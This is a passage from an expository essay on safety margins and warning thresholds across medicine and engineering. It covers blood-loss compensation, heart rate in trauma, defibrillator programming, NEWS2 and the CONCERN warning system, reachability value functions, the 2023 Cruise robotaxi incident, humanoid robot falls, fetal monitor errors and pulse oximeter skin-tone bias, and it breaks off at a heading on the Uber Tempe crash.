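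Physiologists call this compensation. Any system that holds a quantity steady has the same effect on people who watch only that quantity. If someone opens a window in a heated room, the thermometer stays at 20 degrees until the heater reaches full power. The thermometer doesn't show how much heating power is left.

The reserve can be large. Blood pressure may stay in the normal range until a person has lost more than 30% of their blood, according to *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct*. For an adult with five litres, that is more than 1.5 litres. As a result, staff often give bleeding patients too low a priority or treat them too late, as *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement* describes.

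Researchers at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research have tried to measure the reserve itself. *An Explainable Machine-Learning Model for Compensatory Reserve Measurement* gives the definition:

reserve = 1 − (blood lost) / (blood loss at which this patient's circulation fails)

A patient who has lost one litre and would collapse at two has a reserve of 0.5, while one who has lost the same amount but would collapse at 1.25 has a reserve of 0.2. A reserve of zero marks the point of collapse, not the edge of a band.

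Nobody at the bedside knows either volume, so software estimates the reserve from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. This makes the reserve a learned margin, one fit to data instead of written by hand. The data are hard to get because researchers cannot ethically bleed volunteers to the point of collapse and have to use a substitute for real bleeding.

### Heart rate during major bleeding

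Doctors learn to expect a fast heart rate in a bleeding patient. Advanced Trauma Life Support, a widely taught course, sorts blood loss into four classes and lists the vital signs to expect in each. Two analyses of registries with more than 140,000 trauma patients suggest that the course overstates how fast the heart beats when blood pressure is low, according to *Renaissance of base deficit for the initial assessment of trauma patients*.

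In individual patients, heart rate often fails to track low blood pressure. *Does tachycardia correlate with hypotension after trauma?* (Victorino, Battistella and Wisner, 2003) examined the records of 14,325 injured people aged 16 to 49. Systolic pressure was below 90 mm Hg in 489 of them, and 169 of those (35%) had a heart rate under 90 beats per minute. A fast heart rate was also a poor sign of low pressure, since 39% of patients with a systolic pressure of 120 mm Hg had one.

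In the studies that El-Menyar and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients with low blood pressure but no fast heart rate ranged from 7% to 44%. Much of that range may come from differences in definition. The study with the lowest figure counted only patients with a heart rate of 60 or less and a blood pressure of 70 or less, while the study with the highest used a cutoff of 90 for both.

The studies also disagree about what a normal heart rate means for survival. El-Menyar and colleagues conclude that patients with low blood pressure are more likely to die if they don't have a fast heart rate. The largest study in their review supports this, with mortality of 30.1% in patients without a fast heart rate and 22.6% in patients with one. But another study they list found the opposite, with mortality of 21.7% without a fast heart rate and 29.2% with one, and so did Victorino and colleagues,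 with 2% and 15%. It seems safest to conclude only that a normal heart rate does not rule out serious bleeding.

Most of these patients already had a systolic pressure of 90 or less, which scores 3 in NEWS2 whatever the heart rate. An early warning has to work before the pressure drops. *Tachycardic and non-tachycardic responses in trauma patients with haemorrhagic injuries* (2018) looked at that period, using up to an hour of recordings from each of 133 patients whose injuries and transfusions showed major bleeding. Of these patients, 55 had a normal median heart rate.

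Watching the trend in heart rate would not have helped much. Among those 55 patients, heart rate typically fell by 0.8 beats per minute every ten minutes, while among the 78 with a fast heart rate it rose by 0.7. Only 10 of the 55 had even a temporary fast heart rate. The median time until low blood pressure was 8 minutes for the 55 and 5 minutes for the 78, so an hourly check could easily have missed the whole decline.

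Heart rate is sometimes lower when a patient is in more danger. *Professor Niels Henry Secher*, a tribute to the physiologist, recounts a 1985 study of 20 patients with low blood pressure from bleeding. Their heart rate averaged 73 beats per minute during shock and 102 while they recovered with blood and fluids. On the NEWS2 chart, the shock average would score 0 and the recovery average would score 1.

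In the three stages Secher described, heart rate rises a little as the first 15% or so of the blood volume is lost, falls as the loss approaches 30%, and then climbs again. *The non-haemorrhagic vagal response to trauma* (Woods, Turner and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two stages in healthy volunteers who gave blood. When the volunteers had lost 15% of their blood, their blood pressure and heart rate dropped sharply and they fainted. This is probably because the poorly filled heart triggers a reflex that slows the heartbeat through the vagus nerve.

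A heart rate of 75 can therefore belong to someone who has lost no blood or someone who has lost a quarter of it, and no choice of band can separate the two. Treating a slow heart as the warning sign doesn't help, because, as Woods and colleagues point out, pain or fear can also lower both heart rate and blood pressure in an injured person who is not bleeding. Applying the check that Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues used on driving measures, with blood loss as the input that changes, would have exposed the problem.

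### Defibrillators that act on heart rate

In a score such as NEWS2, five other signs can make up for a misleading heart rate. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a device for people at risk of sudden cardiac arrest, uses much less information. It monitors the heartbeat, and if the rate stays in a programmed zone for a set time, it paces the heart rapidly or gives a shock.

The device uses heart rate as a proxy for a dangerous rhythm in the lower chambers, which pump blood to the body. With a zone that starts at 170 beats per minute, it can shock someone whose heart reaches 175 from exercise or from a fast rhythm in the upper chambers that poses no immediate threat. It will not treat a dangerous rhythm at 160. With some settings, the device also checks the upper chambers to tell these rhythms apart.

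The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) notes that the trials showing ICDs save lives had programmed them differently, and that the best settings remained unclear. MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, compared three settings in 1,500 patients who had received the device as a precaution. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes the groups, and Healio (2012) gives the results as hazard ratios, which compare the rate of an event in two groups. A ratio of 0.5 means the event occurred at half the rate seen with conventional settings.

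| Setting | Patients | At 170–199 beats per minute | At 200 or more | Inappropriate therapy | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | Treats after 2.5 seconds | Treats after 1 second | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | 500 | Does not treat | Treats after 2.5 seconds | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed | 486 | Treats after 60 seconds | Treats after 12 seconds, or 2.5 seconds from 250 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

At 175 beats per minute, 2.5 seconds is about seven heartbeats. Waiting a full minute gives many fast rhythms time to end on their own. The 14-minute rule on the hospital ward is based on the same idea.

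There were fewer deaths under the two newer settings, although raising a threshold or adding a delay normally reduces false alarms but increases misses, which might be expected to cause more deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio is 0.24 to 0.85 for the high-rate setting, which is good evidence of a benefit, and 0.30 to 1.02 for the delayed setting, which leaves open the possibility of no effect on deaths.

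The trial does not establish why fewer people died. Unnecessary therapy may itself be harmful, but *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, described the cause as still not fully understood. The result also may not carry over to people who have already had a dangerous rhythm at, say, 180 beats per minute, which the high-rate setting would leave untreated. The conventional settings were probably more dangerous, but it took a randomized trial that counted deaths to show this, because they treated sooner and at lower rates and so looked cautious.

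### The case for fixed bands

Despite these failures, hospitals keep using the same bands for everyone. The Royal College argues mainly that having a shared score matters more than having a perfect one. Before NEWS, hospitals used many different scores, often with local changes, and staff who moved between them had to relearn what counted as an emergency. The group that designed NEWS cut short its debates over exact thresholds so that it could agree on one system. A Swedish study later found excellent agreement between staff who scored the same patients.

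Fixed bands also make testing possible. Before the launch, members of the group compared NEWS with 33 other scores, using 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 hospital stays. NEWS was best at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly need intensive care within 24 hours, and it required the fewest alerts for each such event. If a hospital changes the bands, these results no longer apply to its version, so the Royal College lets hospitals adapt the response but not the scoring.

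In 20 Scottish emergency departments, the first NEWS total ranked 2,003 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fairly well by risk of death. Within 30 days, 5.5% of patients who started below 5, the urgent threshold, had died, compared with 11.3% of those who started at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or more. Patients with a low first total were at lower risk, but they were not safe.

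These studies show that NEWS predicts harm better than rival scores. It is harder to say whether it saves more lives than experienced staff working without a score. The Royal College credits NEWS with a "step-change improvement" in outcomes, but in the same document it calls for more research into that effect. The document also cites a national review of incidents in emergency departments, in which staff repeatedly failed to recognize deterioration or to call someone senior enough. A fixed trigger addresses both failures, because a junior nurse then knows when to call and has a reason the doctor will accept.

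The Royal College excludes children under 16 and pregnant women from NEWS2 because their normal values differ. It also urges caution with patients who have spinal cord injuries, which can disturb heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. Within those limits, NEWS2 has become more entrenched. According to Primary Care Notebook, the national sepsis guideline for England now uses its thresholds to set deadlines for giving antibiotics and calling senior staff.

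### Measuring nurses' concern

The rule that concern overrides the score works only if someone is concerned and speaks up. A nurse who finds the bleeding patient pale and restless may come back in ten minutes even if the score is 0. CONCERN, an early warning system from a team led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University, uses this behaviour to estimate risk. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system calculates a risk score every hour from how often and when nurses assess a patient. The whole care team can see the score.

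The team tested it for a year in two health systems. They randomly assigned whole units, rather than individual patients, to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. This makes sense for a tool that changes how a team works, because the same nurses and doctors would otherwise treat patients in both groups. The trial covered 74 units and 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them with CONCERN, according to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

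Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that patients in the CONCERN units had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The team says CONCERN can flag deterioration two days earlier than other warning systems.

Deaths fell as transfers to intensive care rose, so staff were probably moving patients while treatment could still help. The rise would count against CONCERN only if intensive care were the harm to avoid, and the evaluation of NEWS did count unplanned intensive care as a bad outcome. The benefit also depends on available intensive care beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for clinicians, praised the result but advised hospitals to add such beds before adopting the system.

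The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it shows the value of adding the system but doesn't test replacing fixed bands with it. A 35.6% reduction in risk is also very large for a warning tool, and a second trial elsewhere would be worthwhile before anyone relies on an effect of that size. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, have since studied how much each kind of data adds to the other.

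CONCERN also relies on nurses being free to act on their judgement. In a hospital that follows NEWS2, a total score of 5 requires hourly checks, so part of the charting pattern would reflect the score. On a short-staffed ward, a worried nurse may not have time to return, and the gap in the chart could be mistaken for a lack of concern. A hospital that uses such a system should retest it whenever it changes its staffing or its rules for how often nurses record vital signs.

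## Checking that the margin leaves time and a safe action

If CONCERN saves lives, it does so because staff can still treat the patients it flags. A margin measure gives only the current distance to harm, which doesn't show whether anyone can still act. For example, a car half a metre from a wall may be parked or about to hit it.

### The value function

Control engineers deal with this by calculating a second number, the value function V, using a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Nakamura and colleagues define it, in slightly different notation, as

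V(s) = min{ m(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The first term, m(s), is the distance now. The second is the best result the system can still get from the next moment onward. V is the smaller of the two, so it equals the smallest distance on the best path still available. If V is above zero, at least one sequence of actions avoids harm. If V is below zero, every sequence ends in harm, and the situation belongs to the unavoidable-failure set even if m is still well above zero.

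Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to solve it iteratively. It starts with V equal to m everywhere and reapplies the formula until the values stop changing. Each pass accounts for one more time step into the future.

For a car that is approaching a fixed obstacle and can only brake, V is the gap minus the stopping distance. The stopping-distance formulas for robots and cars are therefore closely related to V, with the action and the assumptions already specified.

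### A car that can steer but not brake

The simulated car that must stay out of a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres shows how far m and V can differ. It always drives at 1 metre per second and can turn at most 1.25 radians (about 72 degrees) per second. Here m is the signed distance to the edge of the circle, not the squared formula.

When the car turns as hard as it can, it follows a circle whose radius is its speed divided by its turning rate, 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 metres. Suppose it is heading straight at the centre of the obstacle, d metres away, and turns hard left. The centre of its turning circle is 0.8 metres directly to its left so, by Pythagoras, it is √(d² + 0.8²) metres from the obstacle's centre. The car grazes the obstacle when this distance equals the sum of the two circles' radii, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres. That gives d = √(1.3² − 0.8²) = 1.025 metres, so the car must start turning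 at least 0.525 metres from the obstacle's edge.

For any car aimed at the centre, V is √(d² + 0.8²) − 1.3.

| Distance from the edge (m) | Heading | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | At the centre | 0.40 m |
| 0.525 m | At the centre | 0 |
| 0.40 m | At the centre | −0.10 m |
| 0.01 m | Directly away | 0.01 m |

The car at 0.4 metres can't avoid the obstacle. It hits it after 0.40 seconds if it drives straight on and after 0.43 seconds if it turns as hard as it can. The car at 0.01 metres only has to keep going to stay safe.

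No threshold on distance alone can separate these two cars. A threshold of 0.525 metres, set for the worst case of a car heading straight at the centre, would catch every doomed car but also raise many false alarms. For example, at 0.25 metres from the edge, a car is doomed only if it points within 24 degrees of the centre, so about 87% of possible headings are safe.

A threshold at exactly V = 0 also leaves no time to react. If the system takes 0.2 seconds to detect the obstacle and begin turning, the car travels another 0.2 metres in that time, so the threshold has to be 0.725 metres.

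### Testing driving measures against the last chance to act

Engineers can use the same idea to test a measure that is already in use. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2023), Yan, Feng and colleagues from the University of Michigan and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) propose doing this with recorded drives. Their method checks, at each moment of a drive, whether any steering, braking or accelerating could still have prevented a crash, given where the other vehicles actually went. A good measure should raise an alarm by the time a crash becomes unavoidable. The method doesn't have to predict what other drivers will do, because their actions are recorded, but it assumes they would have done the same whatever the test car did.

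The team tried the method on three measures:

- TTC, with an alarm below 1 second.
- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM), which assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed and heading, plans the best evasive path, and raises an alarm if that path needs more than 8 m/s².
- The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), which assumes the other driver is trying to cause a crash, and raises an alarm if one could happen within a second despite the best response.

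| Simulated encounter | Crash | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test car overtakes another vehicle | No | Correct | Correct | False alarm |
| Another vehicle cuts in | Yes | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| Both vehicles move into the same lane | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss |

TTC missed the cut-in because its formula did not treat a vehicle still in the next lane as the vehicle ahead. In the last encounter, the vehicle ahead was faster, so there was no closing speed. PCM missed both crashes because the other vehicle did not keep its course. MPrISM's assumption of a hostile driver suited the cut-in but not the ordinary overtaking.

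MPrISM missed the last crash because it treats each vehicle as a circle. The vehicles' corners collided while the circles were still far enough apart to count as safe. Larger circles would have caught this crash but also produced more false alarms during overtaking.

Three simulated encounters with perfect sensing can't show how often each measure fails, but anyone with recorded drives can repeat the test on a larger scale. Yan and colleagues recommend using many varied trips and expecting an alarm some time before a crash becomes unavoidable. That lead time seems essential for any measure that warns a human driver.

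### The action the system will really take

V assumes the system takes the best action available, but many systems have only one programmed response. Suppose the simulated car is 0.7 metres from the edge of the obstacle and points 20 degrees to the right of the obstacle's centre. It would clear the obstacle by 0.35 metres if it turned hard right, but it crashes if its only programmed response is to turn hard left. To check a real system, an engineer should replace "max over actions" in the formula with the action the system will take.

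For many machines, that action is to stop. But stopping can cause harm, and so can moving to a better place to stop.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate the technical causes, and filed a redacted copy of Exponent's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

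The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed in the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car was then 6.55 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 18.4 mph, which gives a TTC of about 0.8 seconds. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact. The car sent that command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

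Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), who also worked on the critique of the RSS formula, disagrees. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, he uses Exponent's figures to argue that the car could have stopped if it had responded immediately when she entered its lane. That is true, but an immediate response leaves no time for the software to recognize her.

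Koopman's argument that the first collision should have served as a warning is stronger. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left 2.1 seconds when a command to brake would have worked. That is a long time for a computer and hard to reconcile with Exponent's doubt that reacting to the Nissan would have helped. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path.

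After the impact, the software selected a response based partly on where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the last known positions of nearby objects. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there, away from traffic.

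The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again 0.05 seconds later with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the difference in wheel rotation as a malfunction. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

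Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. The car carried out a planned response to a situation it had misclassified.

Pulling over makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and other vehicles may hit it. The industry calls the goal of this manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that other options may be safer. With a person under the car, staying still was clearly safer. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

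Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of the software and described an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the crash, so ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. Engineers could have looked for it without driving by asking, for each programmed response, what would happen if the classification that triggered it were wrong. Pulling over after a supposed side impact fails that check because a person could be in front of the car or under it.

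### Legged robots that fall when they lose power

A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop without falling over, but a two-legged robot has to keep working to stay upright. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid robot at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If one fails completely, it is likely to fall and trap whatever is underneath, possibly a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

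A humanoid may fall when an emergency stop cuts its power, so the separation distance has to allow for the fall. If an average humanoid topples at full length, its head lands roughly 1.6 metres from its feet. The robot arm in the earlier example needed a separation of 1.09 metres. A person standing that close to a humanoid would be within reach of the fall, so the emergency stop could injure someone whom the robot would otherwise not have touched.

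Most safety standards require that "no new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". Prather and Keller point out that a walking humanoid may have to take more steps or swing its arms before it can stand still, and those movements could also hurt someone nearby.

Standards usually rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. This works for a simple function, but whether a robot keeps its balance also depends on its posture, the floor and anything that pushes it. The robot can fall when every part is working, much as the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian without a component failure. Prather and Keller found no standard method for testing balance as a safety function. They propose several tests, including one in which engineers destabilize the robot and record whether it reaches a safe position and how hard it lands.

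They also suggest that robots could monitor their own stability and switch to a safety mode when it gets too low. Stability would then be a new margin measure, the distance to falling over. It would need the same check as the others, because a robot that is still upright may already be leaning too far to recover.

The standards for these robots are unfinished. ISO lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft. It covers machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. For other settings, the draft refers readers to standards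 such as ISO 13482. The new edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide that reviewed five ISO texts meant to cover humanoid and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. Manufacturers will probably have to make their own case that their robots can stop safely.

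### The case for plain distance

The main objection to V is that it needs a model of how the system moves and what other people will do. Anyone can check a plain distance with a tape measure, but an error in V may go unnoticed.

If worn tyres limit the simulated car to 1.0 radian per second instead of 1.25, its turning radius grows to 1 metre, and the last point at which it can turn away moves from 0.525 to 0.618 metres from the edge. At 0.55 metres, software that still assumes the old turning rate calculates V as +0.02 metres, when the true value is −0.05. The software therefore classifies the car as safe when it can no longer avoid the edge. The plain distance measurement is still correct.

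Real vehicles need far more complicated models. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate V for emergency swerves on slippery roads. They count loss of stability as a failure, because a car that swerves around an obstacle may then spin. They also require the car to stay safe under disturbances such as an uneven road. Their model uses tyre stiffness and road grip, and a car can only estimate the grip.

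An exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the situation takes more numbers to describe. If each number can take 100 values, three numbers give a million combinations to solve for, and six give a trillion. Jiang and colleagues therefore learn an approximation from recorded driving, but the recordings may lack the situation that matters.

Other people are even harder to model, as the errors of PCM and MPrISM showed. To anticipate the Cruise crash, the model would even have had to predict the outcome of a collision between two other road users.

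These are serious problems, but a threshold on plain distance doesn't avoid them. A threshold of 0.525 metres suits the simulated car only at one speed and one turning rate. On worn tyres, the distance reading would still be correct, but the car would start to turn too late. Both methods have the same modelling error. The advantage of the distance threshold is that it is a single number people can inspect and raise.

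A sensible compromise is to calculate V at design time, using pessimistic values, and have the system act on a plain distance. For the simulated car, worn tyres and a 0.2-second delay give a threshold of about 0.82 metres. Using a plain distance produces more false alarms, including for cars that are driving away. If people won't tolerate the false alarms, the system has to act on V itself, and its owners have to keep checking the model against the machine as it wears.

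## Checking what the sensor measures

A plain distance and a value function both depend on sensor readings. If the reading comes from the wrong heart or describes the wrong part of a bus, even a correct formula gives a wrong margin, and checking the formula won't reveal the error.

### The mother's pulse in place of the baby's

During labour, staff often follow the baby's heart rate with a cardiotocography (CTG) monitor. They usually treat 110 to 160 beats per minute as normal. An adult's resting pulse is well below that, but pain and pushing can raise a mother's into the same range.

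An ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen picks up the movement of the baby's heart. *The Approach to Sensing the True Fetal Heart Rate for CTG Monitoring* explains that the monitor works out the heart rate by autocorrelation, comparing the signal with delayed copies of itself. The delay that gives the best match is the time between beats, so a delay of 0.5 seconds means 120 beats per minute. Autocorrelation works on any regular pulse, including one from the mother's arteries. If the baby moves or the sensor slips, the monitor can switch between the baby's heart rate and the mother's.

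Suppose the baby's heart rate has dropped to 80 while the mother's is 120. The baby's true margin is minus 30. A monitor that has switched to the mother's heartbeat shows 120, which gives a margin of plus 10.

Kiely, Oppenheimer and Dornan (2019), in *Unrecognized maternal heart rate artefact in cases of perinatal mortality*, searched a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of device reports and found 117 deaths of babies, before or after birth, linked to CTG monitors over ten years. In 47 of them, the monitor had probably recorded the mother's heart. Fourteen of these babies had died before monitoring began, so the error could not have caused their deaths, though it could confuse staff or lead to an unnecessary caesarean. Another 14 died after monitoring began, when a correct reading might have prompted staff to act in time. For the other 19, the order of events is unclear from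 the reports.

As a safeguard, many monitors measure the mother's pulse separately and raise a "coincidence" alarm when the mother's and baby's readings are so close that both may come from one heart. Philips monitors show a question mark, and General Electric monitors show two overlapping hearts. For the 14 babies who died after monitoring began, the manufacturers concluded that staff should have responded better to these alarms in eight cases and should have used the feature in four. In one case, the log showed that someone had silenced the alarms by hand. In another, nobody was monitoring the mother's pulse, so the monitor could not compare the rates. In a third, the two rates overlapped five times, but the obstetricians had not read the manual and did not know what the symbol meant. The clinical guidelines that Kiely and colleagues reviewed barely mentioned these safeguards, if at all.

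Staff may also learn to ignore the symbol because two hearts can beat at similar rates by chance. In *Fetal heart rate development during labour*, the two rates were within 5 beats per minute of each other, too close to tell apart, at 4.53% of the moments when both were available, or nearly three minutes in every hour. Pinto, Costa-Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Improvements in fetal heart rate analysis*, used the same limit to remove doubtful stretches from recordings of the last hour of labour. The alarm also misses some errors. If the monitor counts each of the mother's beats twice, her pulse of 70 appears as a healthy fetal rate of 140, which is too far from her own rate to trigger the alarm.

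The error can be visible in the trace. Older monitors often left a gap when they lost the baby's heart, but monitors that use autocorrelation can join the two rates with a smooth line. Kiely and colleagues list other warning signs, including a worrying trace that suddenly becomes normal and stays normal, and a heart rate that rises with every contraction, as a mother's does when she pushes. With this sensor, a margin that suddenly recovers is as suspect as one that drops.

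The 47 deaths do not show how often the error kills. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths they link to a device, but other people report voluntarily, and Kiely and colleagues expect that many deaths go unreported. They also think 47 out of 117 overstates the true share, because staff are more likely to report a death when the monitor has confused them. They worked from written reports without reviewing each full trace, and the manufacturers who wrote parts of those reports have a reason to blame staff. A search for deaths also leaves out what they say is the more common error, in which the mother's pulse makes a healthy baby look ill. For a rough rate, they cite an earlier study that found five unexpected bad outcomes from confused signals in about 10,000 deliveries.

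A later British case shows that the second sensor can mislead too. MNSI's *Safety spotlight* (2025), from the programme that investigates maternity incidents in England, describes a mother who wore a probe on her finger while the abdominal sensor was probably recording her pulse as well. The monitor took up to 12 seconds longer to calculate her pulse from the finger probe than from the abdominal sensor, so the screen showed two different rates for the same heart. Staff took the difference as a sign that the abdominal sensor was picking up the baby's heartbeat.

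If a mother's pulse rose from 110 to 122 over those 12 seconds, the screen would show 122 for the baby and 110 for her, a difference of 12 beats, which is well outside a five-beat limit. Shifting one trace by the known delay and comparing the two over several minutes would show the same rises and falls in both.

### Oxygen readings and skin colour

The finger probe in that case was a pulse oximeter, the same kind of clip that supplies the oxygen saturation for NEWS2. Saturation is the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger, and haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. *Development and characterization of silicone-based tissue phantoms for pulse oximeter performance testing* explains that each heartbeat briefly adds arterial blood to the finger, so the absorption rises and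 falls with the pulse. The device divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part and takes the ratio:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

Skin and bone absorb a steady amount of light, so the divisions should cancel out their effect. The device then converts R into a saturation using a curve the manufacturer fitted to measurements from volunteers. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.64 gives 94% and an R of 0.72 gives 92%.

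In practice, pigment does not cancel out completely. The experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen saturation. As a patient's saturation falls, R rises less than it should, and the reading stays too high.

Doctors had known for decades that oximeters perform differently across skin colours, but a 2020 analysis of hospital records by Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan set off most of the recent research. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the analysis found that among patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had a true saturation below 88% in an arterial blood sample.

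That analysis used race as a stand-in for skin colour and relied on records made for other purposes. The EquiOx study measured skin pigment directly, and staff took the two oxygen readings at the same time. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) gives its results for 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. The oximeters read too low by a median of 1.7 percentage points, and dark skin raised the reading by about 0.5 points compared with light skin. So the average reading was closer to the truth in patients with darker skin.

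This seems to contradict the 2020 result, but a reading that is too low protects the patient by triggering an alarm early, and patients with darker skin had less of this protection. One in five readings was too high, and this was more common in patients with dark skin, according to American College of Cardiology (2025) coverage of the study. Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) reports that the median saturation was 98%, so most of the data came from patients who were not short of oxygen. Carolyn Hendrickson, who presented the study, expects larger differences at lower saturations.

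A larger English study, EXAKT, supports this. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to people with Covid to use at home. It checked 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients against blood samples. All five models read too low when saturation was high and too high when it was low. At any given saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

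That had a large effect at the threshold, even though it sounds minor. People in the home scheme were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Among readings taken when true saturation was 92% or less, the share above 94% ranged across the five models from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for darker skin.

The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy, the square root of the average squared error, doesn't show whether the device tends to read high or low. Suppose a device reads half a point low on average in light skin and half a point high in dark skin, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 2 points in both. The measure is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 for both groups, because squaring removes the direction of the error. But if the true saturation is 92% and the scatter follows a normal distribution, the device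 reads above 94% about 11% of the time in light skin and 23% in dark skin.

The bias probably isn't a constant shift that a different threshold for each patient would correct, because Martin and colleagues found that the oximeters also tended to be worse at telling low saturation from normal as skin got darker. Another option is to use a larger safety margin for everyone. *OCCULT-O2* (Harden, 2025) describes a trial in Colorado that raised the target range for ventilated patients from 88–94% to 90–96%. Such a margin matters even more if a machine adjusts the oxygen by itself.

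The same bias may affect measures based on changes in oxygen saturation. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which scoring by oxygen level detected about 20% fewer of the breathing events identified from airflow in Black participants than in white ones.

Not every study finds a difference. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 hospital patients in which skin tone had no effect on accuracy, though its researchers judged skin tone by eye. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports a study of 50 intensive care patients in which Masimo's device missed no cases of dangerously low oxygen. Some devices may well be better than others, and the five home models were cheap. But even if 5% of patients had a low saturation that the device missed, a study of 50 would find no such cases about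 8% of the time, and only some of these 50 patients had dark skin.

Regulators have been slow to require better tests. The current international standard requires data from only ten people, does not mention skin tone and uses the accuracy figure that hides the bias. The FDA recommended testing on a range of skin tones in 2013, but Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contain any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

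The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft of stricter guidance. According to Martin and colleagues, it calls for at least 150 participants and limits how much the bias may vary with skin tone. But the limit is 1.5 points over a slightly wider range of skin tones than they compared, so models like the ones they tested might pass. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported an accuracy of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a new sensor. That is the same root-mean-square figure, and it does not measure how often the sensor misses low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

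### The Uber crash in Tempe

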